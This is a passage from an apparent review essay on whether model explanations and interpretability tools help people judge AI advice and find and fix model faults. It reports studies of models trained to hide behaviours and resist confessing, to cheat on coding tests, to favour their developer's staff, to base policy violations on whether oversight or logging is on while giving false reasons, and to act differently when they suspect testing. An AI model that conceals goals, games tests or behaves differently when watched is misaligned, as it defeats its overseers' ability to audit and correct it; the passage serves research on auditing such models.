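Some designers instead make people think before they see the advice, for example by asking for their own answer first or by making them wait. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 study of these "cognitive forcing functions" in which people were less likely to follow wrong advice, but also less likely to follow correct advice. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose designs by customer satisfaction would probably reject the most effective ones.

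The experiment with flats suggests that deciding first can help people notice unusual cases, but in medicine it may also make advice less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which computer suggestions made doctors more accurate if they arrived before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. Doctors who have already decided may be less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but also less likely to accept a correct one.

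### Explanations from language models

A chatbot's explanation usually gives reasons to think the answer is correct, rather than describing the computation that produced it, as LIME scores and saliency maps are meant to do. It can therefore help a reader even when it is unfaithful to the model, as long as the reader can check its claims about the world.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how such explanations affect people who don't know the answer. They gave 308 Americans eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers had prepared the answers with real chatbots and made half of them wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three web links, some with both and some with neither. The last column of the table averages people's accuracy on questions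 where Theta was right and their accuracy on questions where it was wrong.

| What came with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People followed answers given without explanations or sources more often when the answers were wrong than when they were right, probably because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often. Sources made them follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often, which is what appropriate reliance requires. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the benefit on wrong answers.

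Even with sources alone, people did little better than chance. They opened a link in only 22 to 28 per cent of the tasks that included links. Forty-five people wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with a source, but some took the presence of links as a sign of quality. The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but earlier research on AI search engines, which Kim and colleagues cite, found that the sources were often inaccurate and that many statements had no support.

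Some readers could also catch an error without opening a link. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People followed the wrong answer less often when given one of these three explanations. Three examples are too few to measure the size of this effect, and the questions may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that explanations help when they make an error visible.

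Many people use chatbots for problems whose answers they can't check. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, simulated this with problems from India's engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished high school but mostly could not solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25 and showed the groups different kinds of explanation.

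| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures support this better for one-sided arguments than for written reasoning. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so they may have learned something from it. Showing arguments for and against reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent, but each figure in the table is based on only about 100 judgements, so this fall could easily be due to chance.

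People's opinions of the explanations were a poor indicator of whether the explanations helped them judge answers correctly. They called the one-sided arguments helpful in 83 per cent of cases and the full reasoning in only 56.5 per cent. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged only 56 per cent correctly, compared with 67 per cent when they found it unhelpful.

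Experts should be better able to check a model's reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone, and the other three had advice from GPT-4, now an old model. One of these groups saw a single diagnosis, another saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the third saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, 7.2 points more than those given only a diagnosis, and 9.7 points more than those given the list.

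These are some of the most encouraging results for explanations, but part of the improvement may have come from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis. The reasoning group still did better after the researchers adjusted for this difference. However, when they considered only cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning gave no significant advantage.

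The rates for wrong advice also weaken the claim that reasoning helped the radiologists catch errors. They followed about 30 per cent of wrong diagnoses that came with reasoning and between 25 and 31 per cent of those without it. They followed the list's wrong first choice much more often, in 63 or 80 per cent of cases, depending on whether its justification was sound. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that are missing from it. The evidence that the list did harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that the reasoning exposed errors.

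### Stated confidence and larger reviews

A model's predictions can also be shown with a confidence score. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, this worked as well as an explanation and took much less reading, but the researchers first had to correct the model's original scores, which were unreliable. Palod and colleagues note a similar problem with language models, whose stated confidence is often too high, particularly on specialised subjects.

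Results with language models are mixed. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites one experiment in which expressions of uncertainty reduced over-reliance and another in which highlighting the model's confidence helped users catch errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from pictures. The study tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words the model was unsure of, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. According to *PaperTrail*, the highlighting and the indirect advice reduced over-reliance but often took more time and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance.

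Explanations can make people accept a model's right and wrong answers alike, and warnings can have the opposite effect. In the 100-case example, suppose a warning leads people to follow only 56 right answers and 6 wrong ones. They catch 14 of the model's errors instead of 10, but their score falls from 74 to 70. A more useful warning would identify which answers to doubt. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of fact-checking, suggests that explaining why a model is uncertain could do this by drawing attention to inconsistencies.

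*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the largest review, found a more favourable result for explanations than the 2024 review did. It used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, including chatbots, and pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. This time, the improvement over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation.

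This result could reflect better judgement, but it could also reflect more agreement with the AI. It measures total performance, which can improve just because people defer more often to an AI that is better than they are. In the same review, AI helped people most where it was stronger than they were, which is also where deferring to it improves performance. The researchers describe the comparison as exploratory and warn that experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways.

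### Who can use an explanation

The experiments suggest that an explanation helps people judge a model's advice if it gives them something they have the knowledge and time to check. Explanations that only make the answer sound reasonable tend to make people accept the advice whether it is right or wrong.

Palod and colleagues' results fit this account when split by how well people knew each problem. Those who said they already knew the answer correctly judged 80 per cent of the model's answers without an explanation, so they had little need of one. Those who thought they could solve the problem with more time gained most from seeing arguments for and against the answer, which raised their accuracy from 47 to 64 per cent. Among those who couldn't solve it at all, accuracy rose from 47 to 57 per cent. The groups were small, but it makes sense that an explanation would help most when someone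 can follow a solution but not produce it.

A doctor can check a named finding on a scan more easily than a heat map. In a busy clinic, she may also need a separate warning that a case is unusual, just as the people pricing flats needed one.

The refused loan applicant can't judge whether the bank's model is accurate, but she can check a counterfactual explanation against her own history. Her legal right to an explanation is therefore more useful when the explanation names a specific fact, such as her arrears. In another experiment described in the medical imaging review, 118 non-experts found counterfactual explanations more understandable and satisfying than LIME's. That is encouraging, but people's satisfaction is only weak evidence that they can spot a wrong decision.

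Developers are in the best position to check because they can spend hours on one explanation, rerun the model on altered inputs, and look for errors without having to decide a case at the same time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this when they designed their experiment. Although seeing the model's weights distracted participants from its error, the researchers had used those weights to find it. They saw that the model overvalued bathrooms, and chose flats that it would therefore overprice.

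## Do interpretability tools find faults that testing misses?

Unlike the model of flat prices, a neural network has no short list of weights to read. A developer who spends a week with an interpretability tool could have spent it on more tests, so the tool is worth using only if it reveals faults that those tests would have missed. The best-known early examples of such faults come from image classifiers.

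### The horse classifier

Researchers call it "Clever Hans" behaviour when a model gets right answers from the wrong clues. The name comes from a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network and an older kind of classifier on a standard collection of 9,963 pictures. Both recognised horses very accurately in the usual test. The researchers then drew heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model and divides its output among the pixels. The neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's map highlighted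 the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

Two experiments confirmed the fault. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the older classifier's decision but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". Both are black-box tests, but nobody had thought of running them until the heat map highlighted the tag.

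It helped that the tag was common. If a shortcut appears in a proportion $q$ of pictures, the chance of meeting it at least once in $n$ randomly chosen heat maps is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

A person who checks ten heat maps has an 89 per cent chance of coming across the tag if it appears on one horse picture in five, but only a 1 per cent chance if it appears on one in a thousand. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore wrote a program that groups similar heat maps from a whole collection, so that a person needs to look at only a few from each group. With it, they found a fault in the neural network that they had missed when they looked through the maps themselves. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding, usually plain blue, that software had added to make the pictures square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

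*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) later found the same horse tag with a different kind of model, which learns to spot anything unusual. So the finding doesn't depend on one type of heat map, although by then researchers knew what to look for.

### X-rays from two sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported models that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a model of this kind. Its 408 positive X-rays came from scientific articles and websites and its 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital, so any difference between the two sources predicted the disease perfectly. The model did very well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

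An external test first showed that something was wrong, and saliency maps then helped to find the causes. The maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows and the edges of the image. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predictions shifted more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

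DeGrave and colleagues argue that an external test alone can miss shortcuts, because a shortcut may also work at the new hospital. For example, patients were positioned differently in positive and negative X-rays in both datasets. Networks could also tell a patient's sex from an X-ray in either dataset, so if more men than women had the disease, a model could use sex as a clue and still pass the external test. They conclude that hospitals should not use such models without explanations. Their evidence supports this better for a visible marker than for sex, because a heat map spread over a patient's chest would not plainly show that the model was inferring the patient's sex.

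Researchers have since found some of these shortcuts without explaining any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small models that each detect one property, such as the sharpness of an image. If a detector can tell a collection's positive X-rays from its negative ones, any model trained on that collection could use the same shortcut. The paper reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one widely available collection and none in three that medical professionals had put together. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes software that checks large collections before anyone trains a model on them and flags images for human review. These methods are more systematic than browsing heat maps, but someone still has to think of measuring a property such as sharpness.

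### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

A developer who already suspects that a model relies on a shortcut can use an attribution to confirm it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* describes a classifier trained on images in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. It sorted 97 per cent of backgrounds with no animal in them into the matching class, so it had clearly learned the shortcut. Most attribution methods correctly highlighted the background.

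Attributions did not help detect a second fault, wrong labels in the training data. The researchers mislabelled a tenth of the training pictures, and the heat map for a mislabelled picture looked much the same as the map from a model trained with the correct label. In a study of 54 people who acted as quality testers for a company, participants firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. They were less sure about the model that relied on backgrounds, and some still recommended selling it, although most noticed that the heat maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture.

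Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, then tested the harder case of an engineer who suspects nothing. They planted three shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in pictures of dogs: a hospital's tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on a shortcut, they took pictures that it had not assigned to the shortcut's class $j$, added the shortcut, and measured

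$$\text{score}=P(\text{the model now predicts } j)$$

They called a model faulty if the score exceeded 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for every shortcut and class. The usefulness of the heat maps then depended on the model and the picture:

| Model | Picture | What the heat maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | With the shortcut | The tag or stripes, but much less reliably the blur |
| Faulty | Without the shortcut | No conclusive difference from a normal model |
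| Normal | With the shortcut | Sometimes a reliance on the shortcut that did not exist |

An engineer who looks only at pictures without the tag will probably see nothing wrong, and one who sees the tag highlighted can't be sure that the model uses it. Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. None of the explanations helped people who hadn't been warned about possible shortcuts. Only one type helped people who had been warned, and only when the shortcut was visible. That type measures how strongly predictions depend on a concept that the user names in advance, such as a tag.

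*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, concluding that some post-hoc explanations may reveal shortcuts nobody suspected. All of this work concerns image classifiers that are small by today's standards. But finding a fault without knowing what to look for is harder in a language model, which can go wrong in many more ways.

### AuditBench: 56 models with something to hide

In AuditBench, the investigator has to identify a hidden behaviour without any hint of what it is. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in four copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Two copies learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and two learned it from invented documents that described it. Within each pair, one copy was trained more strongly than the other against confessing. The stronger training also penalised the copy for confessions it had made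 before. The investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only hold ordinary conversations.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the reply with chosen words, with a helper model | 51.6% |
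| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box. Each uses a helper model that writes many different prompts, runs them on the model under investigation, and returns all the results. Without the helper, the same techniques worked no better than talking to the model.

White-box tools helped with some models and hurt with others. The table gives their average effect compared with conversation alone.

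| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| From conversations | Weaker | Almost none |
| From documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| From conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Activation oracles were among the best of these tools, while SAEs provided little benefit on average but helped in some cases. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when a user mentioned specific legislation. On one of these models, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 with an SAE, whose features pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with either of two black-box tools.

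Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No white-box tool helped to find it. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated staff of different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models trained less strongly against confessing.

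Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that tools which produced good evidence on their own often failed to help the investigator. They give three reasons:

- The investigator used some tools too little. It never tried continuing raw text in two thirds of the runs that offered this, and when it could choose the first words of a reply, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.
- Some tools distracted it. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads when it could have continued asking useful questions.
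- It failed to turn evidence into the right guess. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that handled only the test cases. An SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code.

A more capable investigator might avoid these mistakes, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow. Black-box tools may also do better in this comparison than they would on real faults. Continuing raw text worked best on models that had learned from documents, with success rates above 80 per cent, probably because the models reproduced something like those documents. A model that acquired a bad goal another way might have no such documents to reproduce. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool of either kind added more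 than 2.1 points.

### Pando: when the model explains itself

An auditor can also ask a model why it made a decision. If the answer is true, a white-box tool may appear useful while revealing nothing new. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 small language models to answer yes or no by following a hidden decision tree. For example, a model might see ten facts about a request and decide whether to violate a safety policy based only on the level of oversight, whether logging is on, and the estimated risk. Some models learned to give their true reasons, some learned to give false ones, such as the user's trust score, and some learned no explanation.

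The investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can add:

$$\mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W)-\mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

$\mathrm{Acc}^*$ is the best accuracy achievable with the evidence in brackets. $D$ is the ten decisions, $V$ is the model's own explanation, and $W$ is the tool's output. $I$ measures how much information $W$ adds about the model's answer $Y$ to a new question $X$, beyond what $D$, $V$ and $X$ already provide. If $I$ is zero, the tool cannot help anyone predict $Y$.

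The next table shows the percentage of new decisions that the investigator predicted correctly. Each figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

| Evidence | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| And the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| And plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| And relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
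| And SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| And a circuit graph | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching is a refined gradient method. Reading the model's explanation worked best when it was true. When the explanation was missing or false, the two gradient methods added roughly three to five points, and the other white-box tools made no reliable difference.

To find out why, Zhong and colleagues scored each fact with each tool and measured how much of the variation in the scores came from whether the fact was part of the hidden rule. This accounted for 56 per cent of the variation for relevance patching, 19 per cent for plain gradients and at most about 2 per cent for the other tools. One of those other tools, the logit lens, translates activations into the words the network would produce if it stopped there. Its scores mostly reflected which fact was being scored. It showed that the model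 had registered the oversight level, but not whether it mattered to the decision.

The accuracy figures understate how well gradients identified the right facts, because the investigator often found which facts mattered but not the exact thresholds. For the most complicated trees, every method was only slightly better than guessing. Still, a gain of a few points is modest. A simple program with no access to the model's internals or its explanation reached 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 per cent in the three columns. It was designed for rules that were decision trees, and it took a vote among trees that fitted the ten decisions. A real auditor would not know the form of the rule, which is a point in favour of gradients.

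Pando leaves out much of what makes auditing hard, such as causes that no one has labelled in advance. But it also makes auditing harder in one way, because the investigator could not choose which questions to ask. An auditor with that choice who suspected the logging setting could switch it off and see whether the answer changed.

### CHIVE: faults that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies faults that nobody had planted. Its system, CHIVE, runs a language model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and picks out unexpected behaviour. An AI investigator then edits the prompt to find out what causes the behaviour.

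In one case, a user gave the model Gemma 3 27B an animation script and asked for an explanation. The script contained a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named max and min. It multiplies max by a random fraction $r$, rounds down, and adds min:

$$\text{randomNum}(10,2)=\lfloor 10r\rfloor+2,\qquad 0\le r<1$$

The rounded part runs from 0 to 9, so the result runs from 2 to 11. Gemma wrote that it ran from 2 to 9, and made this type of error in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the two numbers a and b and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused it, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic, and the investigator found this cause without looking inside the model.

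Karvonen and colleagues then used such edits to test white-box tools. They showed another AI model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. Sometimes this predictor could also consult a white-box tool. The table gives the predictor's AUC for 1,294 questions about Gemma. As in the pneumonia comparison, AUC measures ranking. Here, it is the chance that the predictor ranks an edit that makes a substantial difference above one that doesn't.

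| Evidence | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With an NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With an SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Making more tool calls did not help, nor did having Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better instructions and settings.

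The tools did change some answers. In one case, the user had not named a video channel, but Gemma looked up one called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the NLA, it had leaned towards the right answer because the name appeared nowhere else. In other cases the descriptions corrected a mistake, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

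The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The NLA output that the predictor consulted stated the causal link for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

CHIVE leaves out several things that might favour white-box tools. The predictor could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have been too close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. All three tools read activations at particular points, so the result is weak evidence about tools that trace how one part of a network affects another. Karvonen and colleagues also removed behaviours that seemed to have no clear cause, and required each behaviour to occur in at least 30 per cent of answers, which excluded the rare failures that tests are most likely to miss.

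### How planted faults can mislead

White-box tools had looked better on planted faults, in Marks and colleagues' auditing game and in the later experiments with NLAs. One reason is that training a model intensively on one subject can leave that subject in its activations even in unrelated conversations. Karvonen and colleagues describe models trained to keep a secret word. An auditor can often find the word by listing the concepts active when the model begins its reply and picking one that doesn't appear in the conversation. This doesn't work for the randomNum error, because its cause is in the prompt and so looks normal.

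In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the training method affects how easily a planted habit can be found. They planted three harmless habits in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to mention submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The habit was still much easier to find in some models than in others, and the ranking of the methods differed between habits.

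The most realistic version was often one of the hardest to interpret. For this version, the researchers built the habit into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. They also trained new models on answers written by the models with planted habits, without showing them the artificial data that had taught the habits. An investigator using activation oracles identified the habit in 41.1 per cent of attempts on the models that wrote the answers and 16.3 per cent on the models trained on those answers.

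The best results also usually required comparing the model with a version from before the habit was planted, which auditors of a real model often don't have. Szablewski and colleagues studied models of about a billion parameters with harmless habits, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models. But success on one type of model organism is weak evidence that the same tool will work on another.

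Planted faults can also make tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that the training used to plant faults often damages a model's other abilities. The 80 Pando models they checked scored 86 per cent as high as the original model on conversation, and a judge could easily tell their written reasoning from the original's. One model gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. The researchers retrained all 80 with a gentler method that learns from comparisons between preferred and rejected answers. The logit lens tended to become better at revealing the hidden rule in the models whose general knowledge and conversation improved most. It also revealed more in the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* that had kept more of their general knowledge.

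To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues suggest mixing the trained parameters with the original ones:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

In one model with a planted bias about patients' age, the bias stayed about as strong when $q$ was reduced from 1 to 0.8, but weakened with further reductions. General abilities recovered as $q$ fell.

They also planted medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, in models that otherwise answered medical questions well, and had an AI auditor investigate 163 of these models. All three white-box tools they tried helped the auditor find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made the age bias harder to find. In one model, the Jacobian lens showed only the patient's ethnicity, which triggered the bias. In another that had kept more of its medical accuracy, the lens also showed words such as "minimal", which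 pointed to the cautious treatment.

However, a planted bias about women was harder to detect in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. Benchmarks can therefore overstate or understate how well interpretability tools work, and nobody yet knows which kind of model organism most resembles a model that has developed a fault by accident.

### Questions that no test can settle

Defenders of interpretability can fairly object that these benchmarks need a known answer, while developers most need white-box tools when the answer is unknown. For example, researchers can't find out for certain by editing a prompt whether a model behaved differently because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but regard their result as a bad sign for these harder cases. Researchers have less reason to trust a tool in such cases if it can't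 help to explain behaviour when they can check the answer.

The objection is stronger for tools that change activations. When Lindsey's team weakened the signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved in ways that the ordinary test had missed entirely. CHIVE excluded this method. AuditBench tried only two forms of steering, and one was among its better white-box tools while the other was the worst.

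Defenders also say that tools such as NLAs are mainly for suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues tested this claim on four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of odd behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two models whose training had ended before the cases were published, and asked each for five possible causes. For the English messages that received Russian answers, Claude Opus 4.1 named the mistranslated training examples among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. In each of the other three cases, both models named the right cause among their first three guesses in at least eight of ten attempts.

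An investigator could therefore have reached the same hypotheses without a white-box tool, but would still have had to find out which was right. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools may be more useful when nobody has noticed any odd behaviour yet, for instance in searching many transcripts for unusual activations. None of these benchmarks tests that use.

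## Does knowing the cause help to repair the model?

A doctor who finds a faulty curve in an additive model can redraw it. A neural network has no such curve, so a developer who knows the cause of a fault has to make the repair elsewhere:

- In the data, by removing or correcting the examples that taught the fault and training again, as Ribeiro's team did with the newsgroup posts.
- In the training, by keeping the examples but changing what the training procedure rewards.
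- In the running model, by steering its activations or editing a few of its parameters.

Orgad and colleagues see particular promise in targeted changes to a trained model, because retraining is expensive and may introduce new faults, though they accept that such changes are not yet fully practical. But developers can retrain on better data or rewrite the model's instructions without knowing the cause of a fault, so a diagnosis helps with repair only if it leads to a better fix than these.

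### The toxic persona

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI paper by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), investigates the cause.

They first showed that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance or any of five other subjects had the same effect as fine-tuning it on insecure code. When asked how to make a quick buck, such a model might suggest selling counterfeit goods. On 44 test prompts, models trained on wrong advice typically gave misaligned answers about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for the model trained on insecure code. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

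The researchers then compared the models' activations before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on the test prompts and used an SAE with 2.1 million features to record how active each feature was.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had risen and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered with each of these, looking for features that made the original model misaligned when strengthened and the fine-tuned models better behaved when weakened.
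4. They read the texts that activated the ten strongest features.

The most powerful feature responded to the speech of morally questionable characters, so it was named the "toxic persona". Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature made 57 per cent of its answers misaligned. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm.

This suggests how bad car advice could make a model malicious in general. GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training texts. The fine-tuning rewards bad car advice, and strengthening a villain makes that advice more likely, along with the villain's other habits. But the toxic persona is only part of the cause. Steering a model towards it produced illegal recommendations but no increase in factual errors, which the models trained on bad advice made constantly.

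The feature also gave early warning of misalignment. It was clearly more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, although the ordinary test still found no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared once bad examples made up 25 per cent of the health data or 75 per cent of the code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, even though that model scored 0 per cent on the misalignment test.

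The researchers already knew what fault they were looking for, which made the feature easier to find. When they ranked features without using the test prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. A developer who didn't know the fault would have to read through that list and guess which features mattered.

Wang and colleagues repaired the model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on only about 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its misalignment score from 17.7 to 0.1 per cent. Fine-tuning on the same amount of correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5 per cent, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

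This repair didn't require knowing about the toxic persona. A developer who had noticed the misbehaviour could have tried training the model on some good data and finished within an hour. The diagnosis was more useful for explaining the fault and warning of it. The result may not carry over to other faults, as Wang and colleagues caution, and they tried the repair on one of their mildest cases.

### Which features caused this answer?

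Comparing two versions of a model requires a clean earlier version, which a developer may not have, and the features that changed most may not be the ones that caused the bad behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a method that needs only the faulty model.

They collect prompts that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly. For each feature $i$ at each token $t$ of the prompt, they estimate the feature's contribution to a given answer much as an attribution graph does, but relative to the feature's average activity:

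$$\delta_{i,t}=-(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr)$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $a_t$ is the activation, and $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient $g_t$ measures how the model's loss on the answer changes with the activation. The loss is lower for likelier answers. If strengthening a feature by one unit lowers the loss by 0.5, and the feature is two units above its average, its attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1. A feature at its average activation gets zero, even if it could have produced the answer. The researchers subtract the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one and average the differences over many pairs.

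They tried this on a model trained to give wrong health information, using 35 pairs of answers, and on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't, using 148 pairs. In both cases, more of the top 100 features could steer the behaviour than among those picked by change in activity.

Unexpectedly, the same feature ranked first in both cases. It responded to heated political argument, and steering other, well-behaved models towards it raised misalignment by 53 percentage points and undesirable agreement by 40. A developer who weakened this feature to stop flattery would therefore affect much more than flattery. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used steering to check their diagnosis, but did not show that steering was a good permanent repair.

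### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

If particular examples taught a model to misbehave, a developer can take them out. One way to find them is an influence function, which estimates how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m}=-\nabla\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_m$$

Here $\phi$ is the strength of the behaviour, $w_m$ is the weight of example $m$, and $\ell_m$ is the model's loss on that example. The two gradients describe how the behaviour and the loss respond to small changes in the model's parameters. The influence is positive if learning the example moves the parameters in a direction that strengthens the behaviour. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the total loss, which accounts for how strongly the other examples constrain the parameters. Finding $H$ exactly takes far too much computation for a large model, so researchers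 approximate it.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, applied this to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a small model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, which made about 45 per cent of its test answers misaligned. Retraining without a random fifth of the examples hardly changed that rate. Retraining without the most influential fifth lowered it to 40 per cent, and retraining without the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent.

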